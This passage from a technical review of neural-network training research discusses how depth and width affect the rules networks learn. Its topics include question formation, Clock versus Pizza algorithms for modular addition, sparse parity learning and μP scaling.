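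With a mixture of sentences, the seed mattered more. Some runs settled at 100 percent and others at zero, while many swung between the rules throughout training. When the copied statements had fewer than five sentence structures, networks handled those structures but didn't extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, nearly all runs settled on a rule. These swings are a reason for caution about the best depth that Murty and colleagues found, because they counted any run that passed 80 percent, even if it later fell back.

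Zhao and colleagues later tested depth with 80 seeds per setting, on data in which 90 percent of the copied sentences favoured the main-auxiliary rule. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent, and few reached 100. Most six-layer networks reached 100 percent, but some fell to zero. The deeper networks applied one rule more consistently, but in a minority of runs it was the wrong rule, which an average over seeds would not have shown.

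This supports the claim that accuracy rises from shallow to medium depth. It doesn't test whether accuracy falls at greater depths, because Zhao and colleagues didn't go past six layers. The evidence for a fall comes mainly from Murty and colleagues, who trained ten seeds per depth. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop between two and three layers in their bracket networks, but Mueller and Linzen found almost no drop between 8 and 16 layers. A medium depth may therefore be best for some tasks and training settings, but this isn't an established rule.

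### Do networks learn the simplest solution?

A common view is that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that when several solutions fit the data, it tends to find the simplest, which is also the most likely to work on new inputs. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity, and the answer depends on the measure.

In the sorting study, the natural measure of simplicity is the number of attention layers a network uses. With equal starting scales, 74 percent of the two-layer networks used only one layer, which fits the view. But none of the four-layer networks used only one, and raising one layer's starting scale by 30 percent made every two-layer network use both. The evidence for the second part of the view is also mixed, since simpler solutions did worse on long lists in sorting but better in finding a minimum.

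For questions, the first-auxiliary rule looks simpler, so networks that learn the other rule seem to be a counterexample. Ahuja and colleagues argue that they aren't, because a language model has to predict whole sentences and not just the moved word. They tested this on an easier task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "my zebras by the yak swim". They wrote several grammars that could produce the training sentences and scored each one by

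log P(grammar) + log P(sentences | grammar)

The first term penalizes grammars with many rules, and the second penalizes a poor fit to the data. The best grammar has the score closest to zero.

| Grammar | Varied data (120 sentence patterns) | Simple data (12 patterns) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Builds phrases in a tree | −1,006 | −203 |
| Works from left to right | −1,235 | −220 |
| Lists every pattern separately | −5,141 | −311 |
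| Allows any kind of word after any other | −2,355 | −172 |

On the varied data, the tree grammar and the left-to-right grammar fit almost equally well, but the tree grammar needs only 38 rules and the left-to-right grammar needs 63. Transformers trained on these data made the verb agree with the true subject nearly every time. On the simple data, the loosest grammar scored best, and the transformers showed no preference between the subject and the nearest noun. Both results match the theory, but they come from only two data sets. The scores also depend on the data alone, so they can't explain why networks of different depths learn different rules from the same sentences.

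Li and colleagues' bracket networks show how depth could affect which rule a network learns. Some of these networks were trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need only small ones. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but it made the nesting rule more common in networks with two. If the simplest rule is the one that needs the smallest weights, adding a layer can change which rule is simplest.

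## Modular addition: how width shifts the method

Embedding width was one of the settings that switched sorting networks from one method to another. Zhong and colleagues found that width also affects whether a transformer trained on modular addition resembles the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Later papers question whether trained networks really use two different algorithms for this task.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a value called the modulus, *p*. On a clock face, *p* is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores every possible answer *c*. Its answer is the *c* with the highest score.

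### Two ways to add on a circle

Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle, so that *a* sits at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The angle *w* is the step from one number to the next, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. A network can also use larger steps, of the form

w = 360° × k / p

where the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. The network stores the points in its embedding table, often for several frequencies at once.

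Clock adds the two angles. The network has only coordinates to work with, but it can get the coordinates of the sum by multiplying them:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

It then compares this point with the point for each possible answer, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. This gives

Clock score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

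The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum. For 8 + 6, the angles add to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, where the 2 is.

Attention can do this multiplication because a head multiplies vectors by attention weights that depend on the input. If the attention weights are constant, a head can only add the vectors, and the network needs another way to combine the two numbers.

Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points. Its coordinates are

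cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second bracketed part is a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all make 4, and their midpoints lie on the line between 2 and 8. The lines for the sums divide the disc into slices, and the network has to determine which slice contains the midpoint.

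An MLP block can do this without multiplying the inputs. Its hidden units, often called neurons, typically apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network can then use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

With t = w(a + b)/2, subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates turns half the summed angle into the whole of it. Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The result is

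Pizza score for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are.

### Why Pizza needs more than one circle

On a clock face, the extra factor falls to zero as the two numbers move apart:

| Hours between *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra factor | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |

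On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. Pizza gives every possible answer a score of zero for these pairs, so the scores don't show which answer is correct.

One repair is to add a companion circle with twice the step, 60 degrees per hour, which puts 1 and 7 at the same point. If this circle gives the highest score to the answer opposite that point on the original clock face, the result is 8, which is correct. When the two numbers are close together, the companion circle scores a wrong answer highest, but the main circle gives the right one a strong score. If the companion circle has half the weight of the main one, the correct answer gets the highest total score for every pair.

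Zhong and colleagues found companion circles in a trained Pizza network. After 600 passes through the training data, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent, but by the end of training the circles contributed very little.

The more important repair was to add the scores from circles with different frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Adding scores doesn't help with 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, because odd frequencies keep them opposite and even frequencies can't distinguish their sum, 8, from 2. But Zhong and colleagues used *p* = 59, and no two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd. Their Pizza network relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows the extra factor at three differences, chosen because one of the circles nearly fails at each.

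| Difference between *a* and *b* | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

With only the strongest circle in the embedding table kept, the network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. A Clock network still got every sum right with three circles.

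### How to tell Clock from Pizza

Both of these networks were one-layer transformers with four heads. The Clock network had ordinary attention and the Pizza network had constant attention. To study the range in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. It mixes each attention weight with the constant 1:

weight used = α × ordinary weight + (1 − α)

Attention works as usual at a rate of 1, but at a rate of 0 every attention weight is 1 and the heads only add vectors. The researchers trained each network on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs and kept only the networks that got every remaining pair right. Accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish the two methods, so they used two other measures.

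Gradient symmetry compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect on the score, and gradient symmetry is close to 1. In Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Gradient symmetry was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network.

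Distance irrelevance tests for the extra factor in the Pizza formula. It is the average spread of the network's scores for correct answers among pairs (*a*, *b*) with the same difference, divided by the spread of those scores over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for most of the variation, as in Pizza. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues put the dividing line between the two methods at 0.6.

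They also isolated one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. The two formulas overlap, so the 75 percent isn't a sign that the network was partly using Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula, for a modulus of 31, and found that the other formula still explained 81 percent of the variation.

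### Wider networks needed more attention to reach Clock

Zhong and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers with embedding widths from 32 to 512 and attention rates from 0 to 1. The attention width was about equal to the embedding width, and the hidden-layer width was four times the embedding width, so all three grew together.

Clock was more common at high attention rates and Pizza at low ones. The attention rate at which networks switched from Pizza to Clock rose almost linearly with width. Wider networks therefore needed more input-dependent attention to become Clock-like, and widening a network at a fixed attention rate could move it from Clock to Pizza.

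The proposed explanation is that width helps the MLP block more than it helps attention. As the network widens, the MLP block can work with longer vectors, but each attention weight is still a single number. The MLP block therefore does more of the computation, and training is more likely to find the method that suits it.

"The Clock and the Pizza" tests the trend more thoroughly than it tests this explanation. The same kind of boundary appeared with a different activation function, separate embeddings for the two numbers, or an equals sign added to the input. Extended to width 1,024 with ordinary attention, the trend predicts that Pizza should appear. Several tries produced one such network, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 0.995.

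None of these experiments separates the MLP block from attention. A direct test would widen only the MLP block and check whether the boundary moves. The researchers also used the same learning rate and weight decay at every width, even though the best learning rate often changes with width. Training length could matter too, because one network with ordinary attention had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

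### Networks without circular embeddings

The boundary describes only networks whose embeddings form circles. Many of the networks that solved the task perfectly did not meet this condition:

| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |

In the other networks, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks to future work, so their result about width covers about a third of the successful one-layer networks. The pattern was noisier when they included the non-circular networks in the plots. Their experiments provide little evidence about how depth affects the choice between Clock and Pizza.

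Some of these networks may still use circles. To count as circular, a network's embeddings had to match pure waves almost perfectly along the four directions in which they varied most. If two frequencies are about equally strong, one of these directions can mix the two, and the network fails the test. The low shares therefore don't mean that most networks use an unknown third algorithm, though some may.

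### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks share one algorithm, which they base on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a sum into smaller sums. For example, 12 is 3 × 4, and the sum 1 + 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 8.

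A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the exact Chinese remainder theorem doesn't help. McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle. A neuron is active when the sum may be in one of these groups. Adding up the evidence from several frequencies gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest.

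To test this, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including Zhong and colleagues' transformers with either constant or ordinary attention. In every kind of network, replacing the inputs to first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves usually preserved perfect accuracy. They found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in every architecture.

This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the strategy is general enough to cover both Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that a programmer can write with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza could be very different ways of implementing it.

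An overlapping group went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer also use the same internal quantities. They start from McCracken and colleagues' finding that a typical first-layer neuron receives an input of the form

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron with a given frequency, this group of neurons contains only the sum of the two points, which is what Pizza uses. If the shifts are unrelated, the group contains both points separately. Pure Clock fits neither case, because its neurons would receive waves in a + b.

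They trained 703 networks of each of four types. The shifts were nearly equal in transformers with constant attention and in those with ordinary attention. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. In the frequency group they plotted, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc expected from Pizza. They conclude that pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

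The evidence against pure Clock is strong, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. For the positions where neurons were most active, which reflect the wave shifts, the distance was only about 0.03. For gradient symmetry it was 0.78, which they describe as a very strong difference. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks responded to a + b, so attention did some of the multiplication. They kept the embedding width at 128 throughout, so they did not retest the effect of width.

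How a network combines its two inputs may matter more than attention does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that MLPs keep both points separate when they receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Zhong and colleagues had seen a much higher distance irrelevance in similar networks. Sager and colleagues also gave their networks the two numbers side by side, and measured a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every one. These networks have no attention, so a Clock-like distance irrelevance doesn't prove that a network uses attention to multiply.

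### How the level of description changes the answer

A single neuron can look like Pizza even when the whole network doesn't. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed two-layer networks that add the two inputs together. In their formula, each neuron's contribution includes the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), so a neuron contributes nothing for opposite points, just as in Pizza. They then added up the contributions of neurons that cover every frequency equally, with evenly spread shifts. Apart from an overall scale, each answer's score starts at −1 and changes as follows:

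- The correct answer, a + b, gains *p*/2.
- The answers 2a and 2b gain *p*/4 each.

For 3 + 8 with *p* = 23, the correct answer 11 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 (2a) and 16 (2b) score 4.75, and all others score −1. The formula gives the correct answer the same score for every pair of different numbers. The weakness of the individual neurons has cancelled out, leaving only the smaller peaks at 2a and 2b.

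This calculation assumes neurons that square their inputs. He and colleagues trained their networks with ReLU, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training, so the simplification seems reasonable.

Clock and Pizza can therefore be described as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of detail. Both place numbers on circles and combine evidence from several frequencies, but they compute different intermediate quantities: Clock computes the point for a + b, and Pizza computes a midpoint. Researchers still use both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents Clock and Pizza as different algorithms and cites McCracken and colleagues as unifying them.

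Trained transformers don't fit neatly into either category. Those with ordinary attention seem to compute mostly midpoints, with some multiplication in the attention layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that these networks spread across a wide range on Zhong and colleagues' two measures, and Zhong and colleagues suggested that some networks might use Clock for certain frequencies and Pizza for others. The boundary Zhong and colleagues found is probably best understood as a change in how much of the multiplication attention does. Width would still affect the computation, but more gradually than if networks switched between two separate programs.

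### What a wider hidden layer adds

The effect of hidden-layer width is easier to study in a network with no attention. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition in a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has one frequency and two random shifts, and squares its input. With A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, the neuron computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

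The useful term is cos(A + B), because it contains the sum. The neuron's output weight for answer *c* is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂)

The shifts no longer appear in the first part, which is the Clock score, but they remain in the second part and in everything that comes from the other terms. When the network adds up many neurons with different random shifts, the parts that depend on the shifts mostly cancel, leaving some noise. The Clock score grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Making the hidden layer four times as wide therefore doubles the Clock score relative to the noise.

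In this solution, a wider layer improves accuracy without using new frequencies. An odd modulus *p* has only (*p* − 1)/2 distinct frequencies (29 for *p* = 59), because *k* and *p* − *k* trace the same circle in opposite directions. Once every frequency is present, extra neurons only add copies of those frequencies with different shifts.

Very narrow layers are an exception, since they may have too few neurons to cover every frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each trained neuron settles on one frequency and that the neurons are spread evenly over all the frequencies. If each neuron's frequency were an independent random choice, 32 neurons would cover about 20 of the 29 frequencies on average, and 128 would cover nearly all of them.

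Gromov's trained networks also became more accurate with width, and reached 100 percent at a smaller width than his formula did. Training can adjust the shifts so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random shifts. The formula's weights also work with ReLU, though they need a wider layer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for similar weights with ReLU, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as width grows.

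*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) tested ReLU networks with 16 to 512 neurons on addition modulo 97. Only those with 96 or more neurons reached high accuracy. Wider networks also had more regular periodic weights. McCracken and colleagues similarly found that neurons in narrow networks often carry traces of a second frequency, which fade as the layers get wider.

Even when a network is perfectly accurate, more width can increase its margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that the largest possible margin, for a fixed overall size of the weights, requires every frequency. Its construction uses 4(*p* − 1) neurons, or 384 for a modulus of 97. The width needed also depends on the activation function. According to *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for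 Modular Addition* (2025), two neurons are enough if they use a sine function instead of ReLU.

### When networks use only a few frequencies

Many networks use only a few of the available frequencies, however wide they are. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed inputs used every frequency, but that adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. They don't know why this happens. Zhong and colleagues found only a few circles in their transformers, which fits this result because those transformers have trainable embeddings.

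A few frequencies are enough because each extra one makes it much less likely that a wrong answer scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues give a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies are sufficient. For a modulus of 59, five frequencies give at least a 90 percent chance that the correct answer beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough for the same guarantee.

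The random starting weights strongly influence which frequencies a network learns. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) finds that frequencies with a strong signal in the initial embeddings are more likely to survive training. He et al. describe a similar competition inside each neuron, where the frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights tends to dominate.

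Training may also leave much of a wide layer idle. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, and used the size of the first-layer neurons' outgoing weights to estimate how many were in use. The network used the equivalent of about 154 neurons at a width of 256 and about 332 at a width of 2,048, so the number in use roughly doubled when the width increased eightfold.

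Neurons went idle because of how the network was trained; the task doesn't require it. Nearly all the neurons were in use at first, but many dropped out during the delay before grokking, because a weak training signal can't offset weight decay. When Sager and colleagues gave all first-layer neurons an equally strong training signal, the networks used about 254 of 256 neurons and 2,046 of 2,048. At width 256, accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent, and the networks still used the same periodic method.

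## Finding a few relevant bits: why wider networks learn sooner

In modular addition, a wider hidden layer mainly makes the answer more accurate. In a task called sparse parity, a few neurons are enough to compute the exact answer, and width affects how easily training finds that solution.

In sparse parity, the input is *n* random bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s among *k* of them is odd or even. The *k* positions are the same in every example, but the network has to learn which ones they are. Sparse parity is hard because of this search, which the parity of a whole sequence doesn't require. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

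A guess with one or two of the three positions correct predicts the labels no better than a guess with none, because whatever the values of those bits, the remaining relevant bits are random and make the label odd half the time. Even so, 30 examples would almost certainly rule out all 19,599 wrong sets, since each wrong set has an even chance of matching each label. With error-free labels, linear algebra can also find the answer quickly, but gradient descent works differently.

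### Progress that accuracy does not show

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that many kinds of ordinary networks do learn sparse parity by gradient descent. Accuracy usually stays near 50 percent for most of training and then rises abruptly. Two observations suggest that the network isn't trying sets of bits at random until it hits the right one, although the accuracy curve looks that way. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time, even when trained on different examples.

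What happens instead is easiest to follow with bits written as +1 and −1, so that the label *y* is the product of the relevant bits. Take a neuron with equal weights on all its inputs, which is active when most bits are +1. Training changes its weight on bit *i* in proportion to the average of

y × xᵢ

over all examples, where examples that leave the neuron inactive count as zero. If bit *i* is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, leaving a product of *k* − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of *k* + 1 bits. Products like these are slightly correlated with whether most bits are +1, and the correlation is weaker for the longer product.

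The relevant weights therefore get a stronger push. For 51 bits of which 4 matter, the formula that Barak and colleagues use gives an average push of about 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each of the others. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so if the neuron stayed at its starting weights, the relevant weights would take several hundred thousand examples to stand out from the noise.

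Accuracy improves only once the relevant weights have grown larger than the rest, so until then it is a poor measure of training progress. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while accuracy was flat, and random drift could not explain how it grew.

### Width as parallel search

Some neurons start in a better position than others. Suppose each neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in a useful position. A layer of 100 neurons has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a layer of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. All the neurons train at once, so a wide layer searches many starting points in parallel.

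*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) analyses how width helps networks with one hidden layer find the relevant bits. In one version, each neuron starts with large weights on only two randomly chosen bits. If 4 of 50 bits matter, about 1 neuron in 204 starts with two relevant bits. Such a neuron has only two more to find and needs far fewer examples to find them. The chance that a network has at least one such neuron is 39 percent with 100 neurons and 99 percent with 1,000. If 4 of 300 bits matter, about 1 neuron in 7,500 starts with two relevant bits, so the chance with 1,000 neurons falls to 13 percent.

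Width can therefore make up for a lack of data. Edelman and colleagues proved this for even *k*, using networks in which each neuron starts with a chosen number of non-zero weights. The two extremes are:

| Non-zero starting weights per neuron | Width needed | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed fraction of *n* | Does not grow with *n* | About n^(k+1) |
| A fixed number | About n^k | About n² log n |

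They also derived a limit on gradient descent with noisy gradients. To learn every possible parity, it needs roughly

weights × steps × examples ≥ ½ × chance of success × number of possible sets

So more of one resource, or luck, can make up for a shortage of another. But the limit is too loose to predict when a real network will fail. For 300 bits of which 4 matter, the right-hand side is at most about 165 million. A network with only 10 neurons has about 3,000 weights, so 100,000 training steps with a single example already bring the product to 300 million.

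### What 200,000 training runs showed

Edelman and colleagues therefore measured the trade-off. They used inputs of 50 to 300 bits, of which 3 or 4 mattered, networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons, and training sets of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. They trained 50 networks for each combination, about 200,000 in total. They counted a run as a success if the network's error rate on new examples fell to 10 percent or less within 100,000 steps.

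Wider networks succeeded more often on the same data, apart from small dips that could be due to chance. At some training-set sizes, widening the network raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent. Wider networks also needed fewer training steps. Starting each neuron with only two non-zero weights helped further, especially in wide networks.

In some cases the success rate rose, fell and then rose again as the training set grew. The paper does not explain why, but the dataset sizes at which this happened depended on the weight decay. With barely enough data, many networks showed grokking.

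The design somewhat favoured wide networks. Edelman and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for a network with 10,000 neurons and used the same values at every width, so some of the narrow networks might have done better with settings tuned for their width. But the large number of runs rules out lucky seeds as an explanation.

Width helps much less when fresh examples never run out. Barak and colleagues varied it from 1 to 3 million neurons under those conditions, with 1,000 runs at each width. The time to learn levelled off in wide networks. If the networks had been testing sets at random, ten times as many neurons should have made learning about ten times as fast. Extra width mainly reduced the number of runs that took unusually long.

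The two results are compatible. With unlimited data, even a neuron with an ordinary start eventually receives enough signal to learn, so a lucky start only saves time. With a fixed training set, the signal for most neurons may never rise above the noise, and the network may depend on the few that can learn from the available data.

Edelman and colleagues also tested networks on 16 real classification tasks that used data in tables, such as credit records. Wider networks generally did better on these too, especially with small training sets. This fits the idea of parallel search, but they did not check whether lucky neurons explained the improvement.

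### The same solution, found sooner

For sparse parity, wider networks seem to find the same kind of solution as narrower ones, but sooner. Only one set of positions is correct, so every network that fully succeeds computes the same function. A few neurons also seem to perform most of the computation, even in a wide layer.

Edelman and colleagues tested this in a network with 100 neurons, trained on 50-bit inputs in which only 5 bits mattered. After training, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. This small network learned quickly, but most five-neuron networks with new random weights did not. Researchers call such a group a winning lottery ticket, because its success depends on the weights it happened to draw. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reports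 that, in another artificial task, the starting weights of winning tickets were already close to the features the network later learned.

Finding the answer can thus take many more neurons than representing it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, calculated the difference. About *k* neurons can represent a sparse parity, however many irrelevant bits there are. Discovering it depends on effective width, which is the number of basic patterns that can approximately reproduce the responses of all the neurons. A thousand identical neurons have an effective width of one. For networks that start with non-negative weights, the requirement is

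examples × effective width ≈ n^(k−1)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the variety among the neurons therefore halves the number of examples needed. To show that a network can reach this limit, Singh and colleagues designed a special one that identifies the positions in a single step. Ordinary training may need more examples or more neurons.

The variety may disappear once the network has found a solution. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained with noise and weight decay, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. At the end of training, the neurons' input weights point in a finite number of directions that depend on the data. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) works through small examples in which the solution with the smallest weights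 has the same internal representation at every width from two neurons up.

Width can still change the outcome. On a small training set, a wide network may learn the parity while a narrow one fits the examples without finding the rule.

### How a very wide network can become lazy

Parallel search works only if the lucky neurons can change. In lazy training, each weight barely moves, and the features (the values the hidden neurons compute) stay almost the same as at the start. The network fits the data by recombining these random features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task.

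A lazy network behaves like a fixed-feature method. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that any such method needs on the order of n^k examples to reach a low error on sparse parity. Making the network wider does not remove this requirement.

Greater width can itself cause lazy training, as Yang and Hu (2020) showed in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Consider a network with two hidden layers, each with *n* neurons. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the features in the second hidden layer, each of size about 1. The output is

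f = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Under standard scaling, the output weights *v* start at random values of size about 1/√n, which keeps the output at about 1 for any width.

Now suppose that one training step with learning rate η changes the weights between the two hidden layers. Each neuron has *n* incoming weights, and their small changes add up in the same direction. Ignoring constants and signs, each feature changes by

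Δhᵢ ≈ η × n × vᵢ

The output then changes by the sum of all vᵢ × Δhᵢ. The squares of the output weights add up to about 1, so this sum is

Δf ≈ η × n

In a network with a million neurons per layer, a learning rate of 0.1 would change the output by about 100,000 in one step. To keep the output stable, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. Each feature then changes by only about vᵢ, or 1/√n. The output can still change by a normal amount because many tiny changes add up.

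Yang and Hu's remedy is to divide the output by √n and keep the learning rate constant:

f = (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ) / √n

Both the features and the output now change by about η per step at any width. The table compares the two rules, again ignoring constants.

| Neurons per layer | Learning rate, standard scaling | Feature change, standard scaling | Feature change, corrected scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
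| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The first layer needs a separate correction, because its weights would otherwise still hardly change during training. Yang and Hu start its trainable weights √n times smaller and multiply them by √n whenever the network uses them. The multiplied weights start at the same values as before, but each update to them is *n* times larger. Yang and Hu call the full rule the maximal update parametrization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without making the network unstable.

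They also proved that, for a broad family of scaling rules, if training is stable and changes the output, then in the limit of infinite width the network either learns features or acts as a fixed-feature method, but not both. The proof assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Real networks have finite width, so they can still learn features under standard scaling.

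One experiment used Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the lazy limit, the vectors for US cities and states looked random. Under μP, cities and states separated more clearly as the network got wider.

The sparse parity experiments followed neither rule. Edelman and colleagues used standard starting weights, or sparse ones in the first layer, with a learning rate of 0.1 even for networks with 100,000 neurons. That rate is far above 1/n, which probably helped their widest networks avoid lazy training. According to Yang and Hu's analysis, it should also have made the outputs jump wildly at first, but many of those networks still learned the task.

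### The rule in practice

μP is the remedy that *Tensor Programs V* used to make one learning-rate setting suit all widths. Most large models use Adam, a training method that gives every weight a step of similar size however small its gradient is. The rule then takes a different form. For hidden layers, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives it as

- variance of the starting weights: 1/n
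- learning rate: base rate / n

If a learning rate of 0.008 works at width 256, the matching rate at width 2,048 is 0.001. This reduction does not cause lazy training, because Adam makes the steps equally large at every width and dividing by *n* stops their combined effect from growing. Researchers have tested the rule on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters.

The rule also makes it easier to compare widths fairly. *LpWM* (2026) used it for this purpose, though the best learning rate still shifted occasionally.

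### Do trained networks agree once scaling is corrected?

If μP removes the effect of width on training, wide networks of different sizes should end up alike. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) explains why. The hidden neurons of an untrained network are like a sample from one distribution, and a wider network is a larger sample. Training changes the distribution in nearly the same way at each width under μP, but not under standard scaling.

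Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this on image networks and transformers in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They varied the number of channels per layer in the image networks. In the transformers, they varied the embedding width, kept the number of heads fixed and made the hidden layer four times as wide as the embedding. In the main experiments, networks saw each example only once or a few times, which limited memorization.

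Beyond a certain width, making the networks wider changed little. The width needed depended on the task:

| Training data | Width at which behaviour was nearly consistent |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5M (5 million small images), one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs), four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles), one pass | About 4,000 |

The networks had similar loss throughout training and made similar predictions on individual test inputs. Inside the networks, the distribution of neuron values and the pattern of similarities between inputs also agreed. In the transformers, attention patterns became nearly identical as width increased. Together, these similarities are much stronger evidence than similar loss alone.

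This still does not prove that the networks use the same algorithm, since Vyas and colleagues did no patching or ablation. Their measure of similarity between networks also needs some caution. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that such scores need a correction that grows with network width, and that without it they can make wide networks look more alike than they are. The agreement in loss and predictions does not depend on these scores.

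These findings are compatible with the cases in which width changed the method. Sorting networks switched methods between embedding widths of 32 and 80, and most of the Clock and Pizza experiments used widths of 512 or less. These networks may be too narrow to behave consistently across widths. Vyas and colleagues also averaged over large, varied tasks, so they could have missed a change in how a network handles one narrow skill.

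### Where width still matters

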